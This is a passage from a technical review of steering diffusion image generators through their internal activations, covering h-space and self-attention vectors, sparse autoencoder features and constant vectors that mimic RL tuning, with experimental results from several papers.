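The difference makes sense because the sampling was deterministic, so the starting noise already determined the final image, whereas fresh noise added to a photograph hides its content. Wang and colleagues still computed their steering directions from noised photographs because this takes much less work than generating and labelling images, especially for a class that the model rarely produces.

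Directions computed at low noise pointed roughly the same way as those at intermediate noise, but aligned poorly with those at high noise. Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Let δ be the difference between the averages of two classes, and suppose that both classes vary around their averages in the same way, with variance νᵢ along axis i. With noise of standard deviation σ, the direction that best separates the classes has the components

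δᵢ / (νᵢ + σ²)

For example, if δ = (1, 1) and the variances are 9 and 1, the direction is about (0.11, 0.99) at σ = 0.1 and (0.1, 0.5) at σ = 1. The cosine similarity between these two is 0.996, where 1 means the same direction. At σ = 10, both components are about 0.01, and the similarity to the low-noise direction falls to 0.80. The direction hardly changes while the noise is small compared with the variation in the data, but it rotates towards the plain difference of means when the noise dominates. The model describes classes with bell-shaped distributions, and applying it to U-Net activations is an assumption.

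Wang and colleagues learned one direction per class at a single low noise level and reused it at other steps. They made the edit's strength proportional to the size of the current activation, which changes during generation. Over 100 steps, they varied when the edit was active and measured how often a classifier assigned the finished picture to the requested class.

| Steps with the edit | Pictures in the requested class |
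|---|---|
| All 100 | 94.3% |
| Second half | 90.2% |
| Last 20 | 60.8% |
| First half | 24.2% |
| Only near the noise level used for learning | 13.4% |

Chance is 10%. The last row shows that a direction has little effect if it is active only at the noise level where the researchers learned it. It needs many steps to build up an effect, and it still works at noise levels far from that one.

The edit probably failed in the first half because the low-noise direction is wrong for those steps. Another experiment suggests that early steps can still change the final class. It adjusted the predicted picture itself, only in the noisier part of the process, using the average appearance and main variations of the target class. This correction alone put up to 80% of pictures in the requested class, although their quality was poor. Combining it with the later edit raised the share to 96.6%.

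In the same network, steering the last encoder block before the bottleneck gave 97.9%, steering a decoder block after it gave 95.4%, and steering the bottleneck itself gave only 47.4%. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference partly to the skip connections, which also carry an edit made just before the bottleneck. On face photographs, however, steering the bottleneck averaged 96.0% on combinations of gender and age, which fits the earlier results in which h-space worked best on aligned faces.

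The paper derives its directions from a predictor rather than from differences of means. The method fits the predictor to separate the target class from everything else, finds the directions along which its output changes most, and refits it with more weight on those directions. For kuvasz, a white dog breed, this put 30.5% of pictures in the right class, compared with 6.2% for a mean-difference vector, which kept producing dogs standing in profile. The paper reports this comparison for only one breed.

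### Attributes that the prompt leaves open

A prompt such as "a photo of a person" does not specify gender, age or race, so the model fills these in, often the same way each time. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers where this happens in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They generated images from such prompts, labelled the images with a classifier, and trained a linear probe for every layer and timestep on activations averaged over image positions. The probes worked better after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers, and best around the middle of the network.

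Their explanation is based on what each kind of layer receives. If the prompt contains no information about gender, cross-attention has none to pass on, so the outcome must depend on the starting noise. One patch may begin to look like long hair and another like a beard. Self-attention combines these cues across patches until they form one consistent person, so a vector added there can change the outcome. When the prompt names Snoopy, the information enters through cross-attention, and an edit there can stop it before it spreads across the picture. The same applies to "a mouse from Disneyland", which refers to Mickey without naming him.

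Zaleska and colleagues steered by adding the probes' weight vectors, scaled to length 1, at two to four self-attention layers. For each batch of images they chose the target group at random, so that all groups would appear equally often. They measured bias as the distance between the actual and intended shares of each group. If the goal is equal shares of two genders, a 90–10 split scores 0.566.

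The scores for rival methods come from the earlier DiffLens paper, whose method edits sparse-autoencoder features. The learned vector in the table was trained by its developers for the bottleneck. Image quality is measured by the Fréchet inception distance from real face photographs. Lower scores are better on every measure in the table.

| Method | Gender: bias, quality | Age: bias, quality | Race: bias, quality |
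|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.564, 120.1 | 0.752, 120.1 | 0.558, 120.1 |
| h-space editing | 0.408, 166.1 | 0.682, 200.9 | 0.524, 153.1 |
| Learned bottleneck vector | 0.305, 129.4 | 0.052, 113.8 | 0.175, 128.3 |
| DiffLens | 0.046, 112.8 | 0.049, 99.2 | 0.401, 119.9 |
| Self-attention steering | 0.087, 122.1 | 0.133, 114.9 | 0.266, 116.9 |

Self-attention steering clearly beats the h-space method of Kwon and colleagues, which reduced bias only slightly and made the images worse. DiffLens has lower bias and better image quality than self-attention steering for gender and age. Self-attention steering has lower bias and better image quality for race, and it follows the prompt slightly more closely for all three attributes. The learned bottleneck vector has lower bias than self-attention steering for age and race, so the table does not show that self-attention is a better place to steer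 than the bottleneck. The two sites also overlap, since every direction Zaleska and colleagues used included the self-attention layer inside the bottleneck block.

A more direct test compared the two kinds of attention within the same blocks. Steering after self-attention reduced gender bias to 0.085, compared with 0.365 after cross-attention. It also left less bias for age (0.273 against 0.612) and race (0.298 against 0.428), although image quality for race was somewhat worse. Zaleska and colleagues had picked layers by how well probes worked after self-attention, which may have favoured self-attention. When they fine-tuned the layers' weights instead of steering, cross-attention did better for age and race.

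They also argue that the model uses different mechanisms for attributes the prompt specifies and attributes it leaves open. Probes could distinguish a man who appeared by chance from one who appeared because the prompt said "a photo of a man" with 62% accuracy. Across eight such prompts, accuracy ranged from 57% to 89%. But different prompts would leave some trace in the activations even if the mechanism were the same.

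The steering results also count against a sharp separation. Vectors from open prompts reduced gender bias to 0.089, and vectors from prompts that named the gender reduced it to 0.087. The open prompts altered the pictures less. The scores for the named prompts match those in the main comparison. So the distinction between open and named attributes matters for where to add a vector, but much less for which prompts to compute it from.

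Gaintseva and colleagues reported that steering outside cross-attention produced completely unrealistic images. Differences in method could explain why Zaleska and colleagues disagree. *CASteer* normally edits every layer of the chosen kind, whereas Zaleska and colleagues edit a few layers during only part of generation. They also saw images deteriorate when they steered all layers. When they steered "a photo of the USA president" towards Barack Obama in SDXL, using the best 20 of 70 self-attention layers succeeded in 83% of images, compared with 51% for 20 random layers. Using all 70 succeeded in 91% but changed the rest of the picture much more.

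### Choosing the guidance pass

Zaleska and colleagues add the vector only in the pass that includes the prompt, so raising the guidance weight also strengthens the steering.

Wang and colleagues separated the two settings when they steered Stable Diffusion 1.5 towards blurred backgrounds, using about 600 example photographs each of shallow and deep focus. At each step they ran a third pass, with both the prompt and the vector, and combined the estimates as

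ε = ε(without) + 7.5 (ε(with) − ε(without)) + 4 (ε(steered) − ε(with))

A change of δ from the vector now moves the result by 4δ regardless of the guidance weight, but this requires the extra pass. The ratio of foreground to background sharpness rose from 2.25 to 2.58, and the main subject often stayed recognisable.

### Separate vectors for each step, and when to start

Zaleska and colleagues fitted a separate direction for every timestep, but a single vector computed from five steps was enough. It gave a gender bias of 0.08, with pictures at least as close to the originals. Kwon and colleagues had likewise found that they could average their h-space shifts over timesteps with little loss. A shared vector works in cross-attention, self-attention and the bottleneck. Its clearest drawback in these experiments is that it disturbs unrelated pictures more in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

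The starting point matters more. Zaleska and colleagues leave the first 15 steps unedited because their probes are less accurate there, and they found that a later start also preserves more of the original picture. *SteeringDiffusion* (Wu and Summa, 2026) uses a fixed schedule that suppresses the edit in the early steps and strengthens it towards the end, because colour and texture are easiest to change late. Its edit is more flexible than a vector because a small trained network sets how much to scale and shift the activations based on the prompt. A single fixed direction produced about 69% as much change in style when content was preserved equally well.

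The best step at which to start steering therefore depends on where the vector comes from and what it should change. A cross-attention vector can act from the first step because the prompt is already complete. A direction learned from lightly noised images works poorly in the noisiest steps, and much of the layout is already in place by the time it becomes useful. It can still make a face look older, but it is less suited to moving the face elsewhere in the picture.

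## Clamping sparse autoencoder features in image generators

Moving an object within a picture requires different edits in different places. These are straightforward with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), because an experimenter can raise the feature for apples in one corner and set it to zero everywhere else. Clamping a feature in a language model usually means choosing a layer and a value, but in an image generator the experimenter must also choose positions and timesteps.

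### One feature with thousands of values

Researchers usually train one SAE per layer and apply it separately at every position of the grid. With a 16 × 16 grid and 50 timesteps, each feature has 12,800 activations per image, and an experimenter can change any subset of them.

In U-Nets, the SAE often works on the update that a block adds to the running sum, not on the sum itself. If u is the update at one position and timestep, f(u) the feature's value and d its direction, clamping the feature to c becomes

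u′ = u + m (c − f(u)) d

where m is 1 at the chosen positions and steps and 0 elsewhere. The edit controls only what this block contributes. Suppose earlier blocks have already added 3 units along d, and this block adds 2. Setting the feature to zero still leaves 3 in the sum, and setting it to 5 produces 8. Many experiments instead use activation addition at the chosen places, with d as the vector.

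Training an SAE on the text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors, removes the need to choose which image positions and denoising steps to edit. *Concept Steerers* (Kim and Ghadiyaram, 2025) trains one SAE this way and reuses it for any concept. The edit affects the whole image at every step, but it can't directly target one region.

### Four blocks of SDXL Turbo

In *One-Step is Enough* (2024), Surkov, Wendler and colleagues trained SAEs inside the U-Net of SDXL Turbo, which has 11 transformer blocks that receive the prompt through cross-attention. They removed each block's update in turn and chose the four blocks whose removal changed the picture most: one before the bottleneck, one at the bottleneck and two after it.

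The training data for the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) came from running the model for a single denoising step on 1.5 million captions and recording each block's update, a 16 × 16 grid with 1,280 numbers per position. This gave 384 million vectors per block. The best SAEs had 5,120 features, of which at most 160 could be active at one position.

The blocks have different roles. Features in the block before the bottleneck affect composition. In a picture of a sloth at a barbecue party, turning off one feature removed the string lights, and turning off another removed the people in the background. The first block after the bottleneck adds details such as buttons and collars, and the next adds colour, texture and lighting. The bottleneck block's role remained unclear, and edits there had subtle effects, similar to those of bottleneck swaps in Stable Diffusion 2.

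The blocks also differ in how far an edit spreads. Surkov and colleagues strengthened features in proportion to their existing activity and measured the change in pixel colour, on a scale up to 765. At the highest strength, edits in the style block changed pixels by 98.9 where the feature was active and 34.7 where it was not. In the composition block, the figures were 128.9 and 105.6. These figures follow the paper's text, but a caption reverses the two labels. Strengthening a composition feature in one region therefore also changes pixels outside it.

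### From one step to many, and from one model to another

The SAEs were trained only on one-step generation, but they still explained most of the variation in the updates when SDXL Turbo ran for four steps and when the ordinary SDXL ran for 20. Clamping their features also produced recognisable edits in both settings. The evidence for steering SDXL this way consists mainly of example images.

SDXL required one adaptation because, unlike SDXL Turbo by default, it uses classifier-free guidance, which combines a pass with the prompt and a pass without it. When Surkov and colleagues added a tiger-texture feature in both passes, no tiger texture appeared, even at twice the strength that worked when they added it only in the pass with the prompt. Adding the feature in the pass with the prompt and subtracting it in the other worked best. This may be because the guidance formula does not amplify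 an edit made in both passes, but multiplies the effect of an edit with opposite signs by 2w − 1, or 9 at a guidance weight w of 5. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) uses the same method on Stable Diffusion's text encoder.

For FLUX-schnell, a diffusion transformer, Surkov and colleagues trained a new SAE on layer 18, which had unusually large activations and a strong effect on the image. The SAE had 12,288 features, with 20 active at a time. They got good results by adding a feature's direction to the output of every layer from 18 onwards, a much heavier intervention than editing one block. Although the features again came from one-step generation, they also worked in four-step runs and in 25-step runs of FLUX-dev, a related model. The evidence is again a set of examples.

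Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of transfer in *D-Scope*. They trained SAEs on SANA-Sprint, a one-step diffusion transformer, and reused them on SANA, its slower teacher model. Relative to a strong reference edit in each model, the features worked about equally well in both. They trained no SAEs on SANA itself, so it is unknown how much better, if at all, those would have worked there.

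### Comparisons with unsparsified activation differences

No published work appears to compare clamping in image generators with adding a mean-difference vector computed from many examples. The closest comparisons use the difference between two images.

Surkov and colleagues built a benchmark from 296 prompt pairs in nine edit categories. In one pair, the prompts describe a bunny and a pig with big eyes. They generated both pictures from the same noise and ranked SAE features by how much more they contributed to the pig than to the bunny. They then regenerated the bunny while adding the top pig features and subtracting the top bunny features. One baseline did the same with individual neurons, and another added the pig's whole update and subtracted the bunny's.

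For the same amount of change to the image, SAE features brought it closer to the new prompt than either baseline in every category except deleting an object. The whole-update baseline was still highly effective. The SAE edit approached this baseline as more features were transferred, so the SAE's advantage lies in transferring only part of the difference.

Xu and colleagues set a harder task, with one feature per edit and no access to activations from the desired picture. To find a feature for "red dress", they took the 64 image patches that most activated each feature, averaged their representations in a network similar to CLIP, and chose the feature whose average best matched the words. Subtracting the representation of "dress" before matching made the search favour redness over dresses, and raised the average gain on SANA-Sprint from 21.8 to 30.6. The choice of feature therefore matters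 in image generators, as it does in language models.

The reference edit adds the difference in activations between the original picture and one generated from a new prompt. In the table, the gain is how much better the target region matches the requested description, and the side effect is how much the picture changes outside that region. Both are multiplied by 1,000, and the last column shows the dictionary with the largest gain out of 15.

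| Model | New prompt: gain, side effect | Activation difference: gain, side effect | Single SAE feature: gain, side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 37.9, 392.8 | 38.8, 147.4 | 33.4, 165.6 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 36.4, 289.6 | 29.0, 59.5 | 22.6, 54.3 |
| SANA | 39.3, 421.1 | 34.8, 219.2 | 30.0, 242.0 |

A single feature thus achieved 78% to 86% of the gain from the activation difference, and it was no more precise than the activation difference in the two SANA models. The scores are probably inflated, because Xu and colleagues picked the best strength separately for every case. The main results also include no random directions for comparison. The two studies don't contradict each other, because Surkov and colleagues could combine many features and choose them using the desired picture's activations, whereas Xu and colleagues had only a phrase and one feature.

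### Supervised features at the bottleneck

Other researchers have added labels or training to connect features to concepts. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) introduced DiffLens, which trains an SAE on a diffusion model's hidden states, identifies the features behind a bias and rescales them. DiffLens builds on the earlier work on h-space and reduced gender and age bias more than self-attention steering did.

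He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, trained an SAE with 65,536 features on the bottleneck of a face generator. For each concept, they then learned a linear map from feature values to a shift of the bottleneck activation, using nearly the same CLIP-based training as Kwon and colleagues. When they select a single feature i, the shift at each position is

Δh = α zᵢ wᵢ

where zᵢ is the feature's current value and wᵢ is its column of the learned map. The feature determines where and how strongly the edit acts, but the direction comes from the supervised training and not from the SAE's decoder. Where zᵢ is zero, nothing happens, whatever the strength α.

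He and colleagues scored edits by dividing the average change in the target attribute by the average change in other attributes. For smiling, CASL scored 4.47, against 3.20 for Kwon and colleagues' method and 3.36 for the best rival. For the other four attributes, its lead over the best rival was only 0.03 to 0.13, which is too small to show that CASL is better, given 32 images per attribute and standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.2. The score also doesn't depend on the direction of the change, so an edit that removed smiles could score as well as one that added them. CASL preserved the person's identity better than Kwon and colleagues' method for all five attributes, but part of this advantage may come from gentler edits, because CASL shifts the bottleneck only once during sampling.

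### Removing styles and objects

*SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) uses SAE features to stop a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 from producing chosen concepts. It trains one SAE for styles and one for objects, each on activations from a single block after the bottleneck across all 50 timesteps. At each timestep, it selects the features that contribute much more to images with the concept than to images without it, which for objects is about two features on average. When a selected feature is more active than usual, the method multiplies its value by a negative number, similar to how *CASteer* reverses a component.

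The test covered 50 styles and 20 objects, with classifiers judging the images.

| Target | Concept removed | Others of the same kind kept | Other kind kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Styles | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| Objects | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% | 83.7% |

For styles, the best of nine rival methods averaged 91.2%. For objects, a method that retrains the model scored 94.3%, which was better than SAeUron. Removing an object also damaged the style of almost a quarter of the pictures. SAeUron held up well against prompts optimised to bring a removed concept back. It slowed generation by about 10%.

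The setting was favourable because the SAEs had been trained on prompts naming the styles and objects used in the test. Removal was less accurate for concepts missing from the SAEs' training data. *SAEmnesia* (2025) also criticises the unsupervised training for spreading one concept over several features, which makes removal more laborious, and trains the SAE with supervision instead.

### The same feature early and late in generation

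A single SAE can work across timesteps only if its features remain useful throughout denoising. Surkov and colleagues found that in SDXL Turbo and SDXL, the set of active features settled quickly and then changed little between steps. But a feature's effect on the image can change even while it keeps responding to the same content.

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) tested edits at different stages of generation in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained separate SAEs for the start, middle and end of generation and edited the bottleneck block. In the early stage, they could confine a bee, a book or a dog to a chosen quarter of the picture. In the middle stage, the same kind of edit no longer moved objects, and one attempt to move a large book instead turned a teacup into a second book.

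Style edits showed the opposite pattern. Applying a cartoon feature early rearranged the scene without making it a cartoon, applying it in the middle stage gave the picture a cartoon look without rearranging it, and applying it at the end changed only fine texture. The researchers had to match features between the SAEs for different stages by comparing the names of objects that activated them. This is a weak way to match styles, so the early "cartoon" feature may not have represented cartoons at all. The layout results don't depend on this matching, because each SAE had its own features labelled "bee", "book" or "dog".

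*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) measured how well activations at one timestep predict those at a later one. In a 50-step run of Stable Diffusion 1.5, sampled at six timesteps, a linear map fitted from one sampled activation to the next explained 67% of the later activation's variance, while copying the earlier activation unchanged explained 57%.

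They then trained an SAE on whole sequences of activations, replacing each activation after the first with the part that the linear map did not predict. Each feature in this SAE has a different direction at every timestep. For 64% of features, at least three fifths of the unpredicted change fell between one pair of sampled timesteps. The same was true of 4% of features in an SAE trained on the unprocessed sequences. Whether features look persistent or tied to one moment therefore depends partly on what the SAE is trained to reconstruct.

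When the prompt switched partway through generation, for example from a cat to a tiger, the five features of the new SAE that changed most identified the moment of the switch in 60% of cases. The SAE trained on unprocessed sequences managed only 25%, the same as chance. The new SAE's features also located a change of class label in a diffusion transformer better than a shared dictionary did. For steering, however, the designs performed about equally well, so a shared direction is nearly as effective.

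### Features that respond to a concept without producing it

The images that most activate a feature can suggest a clear meaning, but editing the feature doesn't always have the effect you'd expect from them. Surkov and colleagues examined the nine most active features in the detail block for the sloth picture. Strengthening or weakening a feature had the expected effect for six of them, but not for the other three, including one that clearly responded to pavilions. Features in this block seem to need suitable activity in other blocks before they affect the image.

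CASL quantifies this gap. The single best feature for a concept predicted whether a face had the attribute with only 66% to 76% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Sixteen features together reached 82% to 99%. But editing several features at once made the smile edit less precise, and precision fell further as the edit got stronger. The features that help to recognise a smile thus also affect other attributes.

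Deleting an object often fails in a different way. When Surkov and colleagues suppressed the features of a laptop on a table, the laptop reappeared elsewhere in the picture. The prompt still included a laptop, and the edit applied only to the area where the laptop had originally been.

Raising a feature's strength does not reliably improve the edit. In an example from Xu and colleagues, doubling the strength of a feature for a red dress brought the dress no closer to the description but nearly doubled the change to the rest of the picture. Tinaz and colleagues needed a high strength to move objects early in generation, probably because the skip connections and the guidance pass that runs without the prompt both bypass the edit. In the middle stage, their attempts to move objects distorted the image.

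Reconstruction error damages the image even when no feature is changed. With 10 active features per position, Surkov and colleagues' SAEs explained 59% to 74% of the variance in the four blocks. The SAE for the composition block explained the most variance, but replacing that block's update with the SAE's reconstruction changed pixels by 65 on average, compared with 40 to 44 for the other blocks, because a small error matters more in a block with more influence. To avoid this damage, Surkov and colleagues, like Tinaz and colleagues, add feature directions to the original activation, while Cywiński and Deja add the error back after decoding.

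Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee useful features. Xu and colleagues trained 150 SAEs, one of which explained 99.97% of the variance while using only 1.5% of its features. But only 0.5% of the features they sampled from it were active in the 64 images their search required, which left few directions to choose from for any requested edit.

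## Diffusion transformers and constant vectors that reproduce reinforcement learning

Recent text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX use transformer blocks instead of a U-Net. The blocks keep two residual streams, one for text tokens and one for image patches, with separate weights for each. The streams exchange information through joint attention, in which every token can attend to all text and image tokens, rather than through separate cross-attention layers. As *Generative Models* (2026) describes, each block updates both streams, so the text representation changes along with the image, unlike the fixed prompt vectors in a U-Net's cross-attention.

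The text stream therefore picks up information about the image. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the text tokens for requested objects in FLUX.1-dev. The probes predicted whether the object would be missing from the final image with up to 91.0% accuracy in the middle layers, but were little better than chance in the early layers. FLUX also has later blocks that process text and image tokens together with shared weights.

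These models predict a velocity, the direction from the picture towards the noise, instead of the noise itself. Classifier-free guidance combines two velocities the same way it combines two noise estimates.

### Replacing a tuned model with 188 vectors

Developers often finish training an image generator with reinforcement learning (RL). The model generates images, a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring images more likely. The score, or reward, may depend on whether requested words are legible, whether all requested objects are present, or how highly a model of human preferences rates the image. Because different prompts ask for different words and objects, one would expect the changes needed to improve the images to depend on the prompt.

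Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, tested how much of it a constant could reproduce. They froze the original generator and added a vector to every token at the output of every block:

h′ = h + s

The vector s depends on the block, the stream, the guidance pass and the half of the timestep schedule, but is the same for every prompt, token and starting noise. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium has 47 block outputs (24 for the image and 23 for the text), so two passes and two halves give 188 vectors. Together they contain 0.29 million numbers, compared with 18.8 million in the weight update from RL.

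To fit the vectors, Meral and colleagues added noise to images from the RL-tuned model and minimised the squared difference between the two models' velocities:

mean of ‖velocity(original + s) − velocity(tuned)‖²

This fit does not use the reward. A baseline method computes a mean-difference vector for each block by subtracting the block's average activation in the original model from its average in the tuned model. The table shows how much of the tuned model's improvement in reward each method recovered.

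| Model | Reward | Mean-difference vectors | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Preference (PickScore) | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, less constrained RL | Preference (PickScore) | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Legible text | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Object composition | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Preference (PickScore) | 64.7% | 90.0% |
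| FLUX.1-dev | Preference (HPSv2.1) | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| Wan2.1 (video) | Preference (HPSv3) | 59.3% | 111.9% |
| Wan2.2 (video) | Rule-based tasks | 60.8% | 89.8% |

On the text-rendering test, the original model wrote the requested words correctly in 21.4% of cases, the tuned model in 62.9% and the steered model in 60.2%. The fitted vectors raised the preference score by 1.4 points, while random vectors of the same lengths lowered it by 4.7.

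The video results are less certain. Meral and colleagues evaluated six RL-tuned video models and used the only two that had clearly improved on the reward they measured. For Wan2.2, the 95% interval is 76% to 106%. The vectors can exceed 100% because they are fitted to the tuned model's velocity rather than its reward, and the remaining error may happen to raise the reward.

### Why the average misses most of the gain

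For human preference, the averaged vectors point in nearly the right direction but are too short. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, they raised PickScore by 0.95 points. Rescaling them to the lengths of the fitted vectors increased the gain to 1.23 points, compared with 1.42 for the fitted vectors.

For legible text, the averaged vectors also point in the wrong direction. Meral and colleagues removed the component of the fitted vectors that lay along the averaged ones, and the remainder kept 96% of the improvement.

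A constant vector can reproduce the effect of RL using a direction that the average activation change misses. For example, suppose a later layer computes y = ab + c from three coordinates of an activation, and b is 1 for one prompt and −1 for another. RL raises c by 1 for the first prompt and lowers it by 1 for the second, so y changes by +1 and −1. These changes in c average to zero and the other coordinates don't change, so the mean-difference vector is zero. But adding 1 to a for both prompts changes y by the same amounts as RL. Fitting can find this solution because it compares outputs, whereas averaging uses only the changes in activations.

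If later layers responded to every activation in the same linear way, the average would be the best constant vector. But averaging did poorly on text and composition, which suggests that the fitted vectors depend heavily on how later layers combine them with information from the prompt.

### From one constant to different pictures

Meral and colleagues traced this combination to joint attention in Stable Diffusion 3.5. Each token has a key, which determines how much attention it receives, and a value, which is what it passes on. Let m be the share of an image patch's attention that goes to text tokens, q the patch's query (the vector it compares with the keys) and d the length of q. If every text key shifts by the same vector δ, the share becomes m′, where

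m′ / (1 − m′) = m / (1 − m) · exp(q · δ / √d)

If two patches each give half of their attention to the text, and q · δ / √d is 1 for the first patch and −1 for the second, their shares become 73% and 27%. The same δ therefore makes the first patch take in more of the prompt's content and the second less. In the real model, normalisation before attention also makes the shift differ somewhat between text tokens.

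This mechanism doesn't exist in ordinary cross-attention, where image patches attend only to text. A shared shift multiplies all the attention weights by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. In Wan2.1, which uses cross-attention, adding a constant only to the keys' input recovered 1% of the RL gain, while adding a constant to the whole text input of each block, which also changes the values, recovered 95%.

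An experiment in Stable Diffusion 3.5 confirmed that the steering vectors act mostly through the text keys and values that image patches attend to. Meral and colleagues left the vectors in place but gave the image patches the text keys and values of the unsteered model. Only 20.5% of the improvement in legible text and 10.5% of the improvement in preference remained. In the same test, the RL-tuned models kept 26.4% and 24.5% of their respective gains. When the text-tuned model instead received keys and values from the original model steered for text, it kept 95.2% of its gain. With vectors fitted for preference, it kept 44.0%, so the effect is partly specific to the reward.

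### Guidance arithmetic

As in the U-Nets, guidance multiplies a change in the velocity predicted with the prompt by w and a change in the velocity predicted without it by 1 − w. At w = 4.5, the scale Meral and colleagues used for Stable Diffusion 3.5, these factors are 4.5 and −3.5. Suppose the steering vectors move the first velocity by 1 in a useful direction and the second by 0.8 in the same direction. The guided velocity then moves by 4.5 − 2.8 = 1.7. Steering only the pass with the prompt would move it by 4.5, and steering only the pass without the prompt would move it by −2.8.

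Applying all the vectors raised PickScore by 1.42 points. Applying only those for the pass with the prompt raised it by 1.50, while applying only those for the pass without the prompt lowered it by 1.34. Fitting separate vectors for the two passes added 0.16 points, compared with 0.03 for fitting separate vectors for the two halves of the schedule. FLUX.1-dev was trained to imitate guidance in a single pass, so it has only one pass to edit.

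Most of the improvement came from the early timesteps and the text stream. Using only the 23 vectors that act on the text stream during the first half of the schedule, in the pass with the prompt, recovered 89.5% of the gain in legible text and 73.7% of the gain in preference.

### The need for a tuned model or a reward

Fitting the vectors requires an RL-tuned model to imitate, so it doesn't avoid the need for RL. Meral and colleagues also ran RL on the original generator, training only the steering vectors. This recovered 104.6% of the tuned model's gain in legible text and 103.6% of its gain in preference. In blind comparisons, 25 people rated the resulting images about equal to those of the tuned models. The procedure still needs a reward and took 123 to 183 GPU-hours, whereas a mean-difference vector for a concept such as Snoopy needs only pairs of prompts.

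The vectors also don't identify a unique direction for legible text. Two fits from different starting points performed almost equally well, but their vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.33. Nor do the results show that the tuned model itself works by adding a constant. Its weight update changes each token differently. The fitted vectors recovered 94% of the reward, which measures only part of what changed, but closed only 69% of the gap between the velocities of the original and text-tuned models.

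The vectors also reproduced unwanted effects of RL. Images from the preference-tuned model had 55% of the original's colour variation, and images generated from different starting noise for the same prompt were about half as varied. Steering the original model reduced both kinds of variation by nearly the same amounts.

Constant vectors were less effective when the model had to learn something new. Meral and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on pictures of six invented people, then fitted constant vectors to the results. The vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the improvement in facial likeness and often gave the right general appearance but the wrong identity. A weight update of the same size, which can treat each input differently, recovered 81% to 91%. On the RL-tuned image models, the same kind of update had no detectable advantage over the constant vectors. They hypothesize that this kind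 of RL mainly steers a generator towards what it can already do. All eight RL-tuned models were trained with policy-gradient methods, so other ways of training on a reward remain untested.

### Mean-difference vectors from prompts

Averaging works better in the same architectures when it contrasts prompts with and without a concept. In *SHIFT*, Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026) used this contrast to remove concepts from FLUX. They recorded text-stream activations for 20 to 135 prompt pairs and computed a separate mean-difference vector for each text position at each of the 19 two-stream blocks.

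A steering method can edit either the update a block adds to the residual stream or the stream after the addition. For example, a coordinate might enter a block at 2 without the concept and the block adds 1, giving 3. With the concept, it enters at 5 and the block adds 2, giving 7. Steering only the update from 1 to 2 gives 4, because the input still lacks the concept. Adding the difference between the two outputs, 4, to the original output of 3 gives the correct 7.

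This argument is exact for one block and one pair of prompts. If every block receives its full difference, the edits can overlap, because a later block's input already contains the earlier correction. Meral and colleagues avoided this overlap when computing their averaged vectors by measuring each block with the earlier vectors applied. SHIFT instead scales its vectors to length 1 and tunes their strength. Steering the stream removed Snoopy about as well as steering the attention output, and it changed pictures of other subjects less.

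SHIFT also adjusts the strength to the prompt, multiplying it by the similarity between the prompt and the concept's name, within limits, and by a factor that rises when a classifier detects the concept in the activations. In FLUX.1-schnell, a four-step model, this reduced the number of exposed body parts that a detector found from 612 to 105. The best competing method, which retrains the model, left 342. Without the similarity factor, a suitable strength left 85 but slightly lowered image quality, so steering a single concept doesn't require this factor.

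Vectors from FLUX.1-schnell also worked in FLUX.1-dev. They left 156 detections, compared with 152 for FLUX.1-dev's own vectors and 605 without steering. As with SDXL-Turbo and SDXL, this is an easy case of transfer because the two models are closely related.

One set of vectors from the first timestep worked as well as separate sets for each step. Steering only the first two of four steps lowered the Snoopy score from 28.0 to 18.8, compared with 18.7 for steering all four. Steering only the last two left it at 26.5, the same as when Konovalova and colleagues left the blocks unedited and changed only the summary of the prompt that FLUX also receives. They cite an analysis in which text features account for 89.9% of the measured influence on FLUX.1-schnell's output at the first step and 5.4% at the last. Edits to the text stream therefore have to come early, unlike the image-based directions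 in U-Nets that worked best late.

SHIFT was less effective on small objects. At the highest strength tested, glasses still appeared in 52% of pictures, down from 93%, and the rest of the picture changed considerably.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation*, used a single vector for the whole network. They first added noise to individual blocks of Stable Diffusion 3.5. Noise in the early blocks made pictures unrecognisable, noise in the middle blocks changed the main subject, and noise in the late blocks altered only details. They therefore computed the difference in activations between an unwanted concept and a safe one in a middle block's text stream, and added it to the early and middle blocks at every timestep. The rate at which a classifier recognised the unwanted celebrity fell from 60% to 2% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and from 61% to 1% in FLUX.1.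 Naming the celebrity in a negative prompt reduced the rate to 3% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 but only to 53% in FLUX.1. Li and colleagues argue that steering methods from language models are unsuited to this architecture, but their own method also adds a difference of activations to a residual stream.

Directions computed from averages can also improve composition. Baek and colleagues subtracted the average key of objects that appeared in the picture from the average key of objects that did not. Adding this "missing" direction to the text tokens for the requested objects, early in generation, made the objects more likely to appear. With two requested objects, the score rose from 0.81 to 0.92 in FLUX.1-dev and from 0.82 to 0.89 in Stable Diffusion 3.5. With six, it rose from 0.18 to 0.40 in FLUX.1-dev and from 0.24 to 0.35 in Stable Diffusion 3.5.

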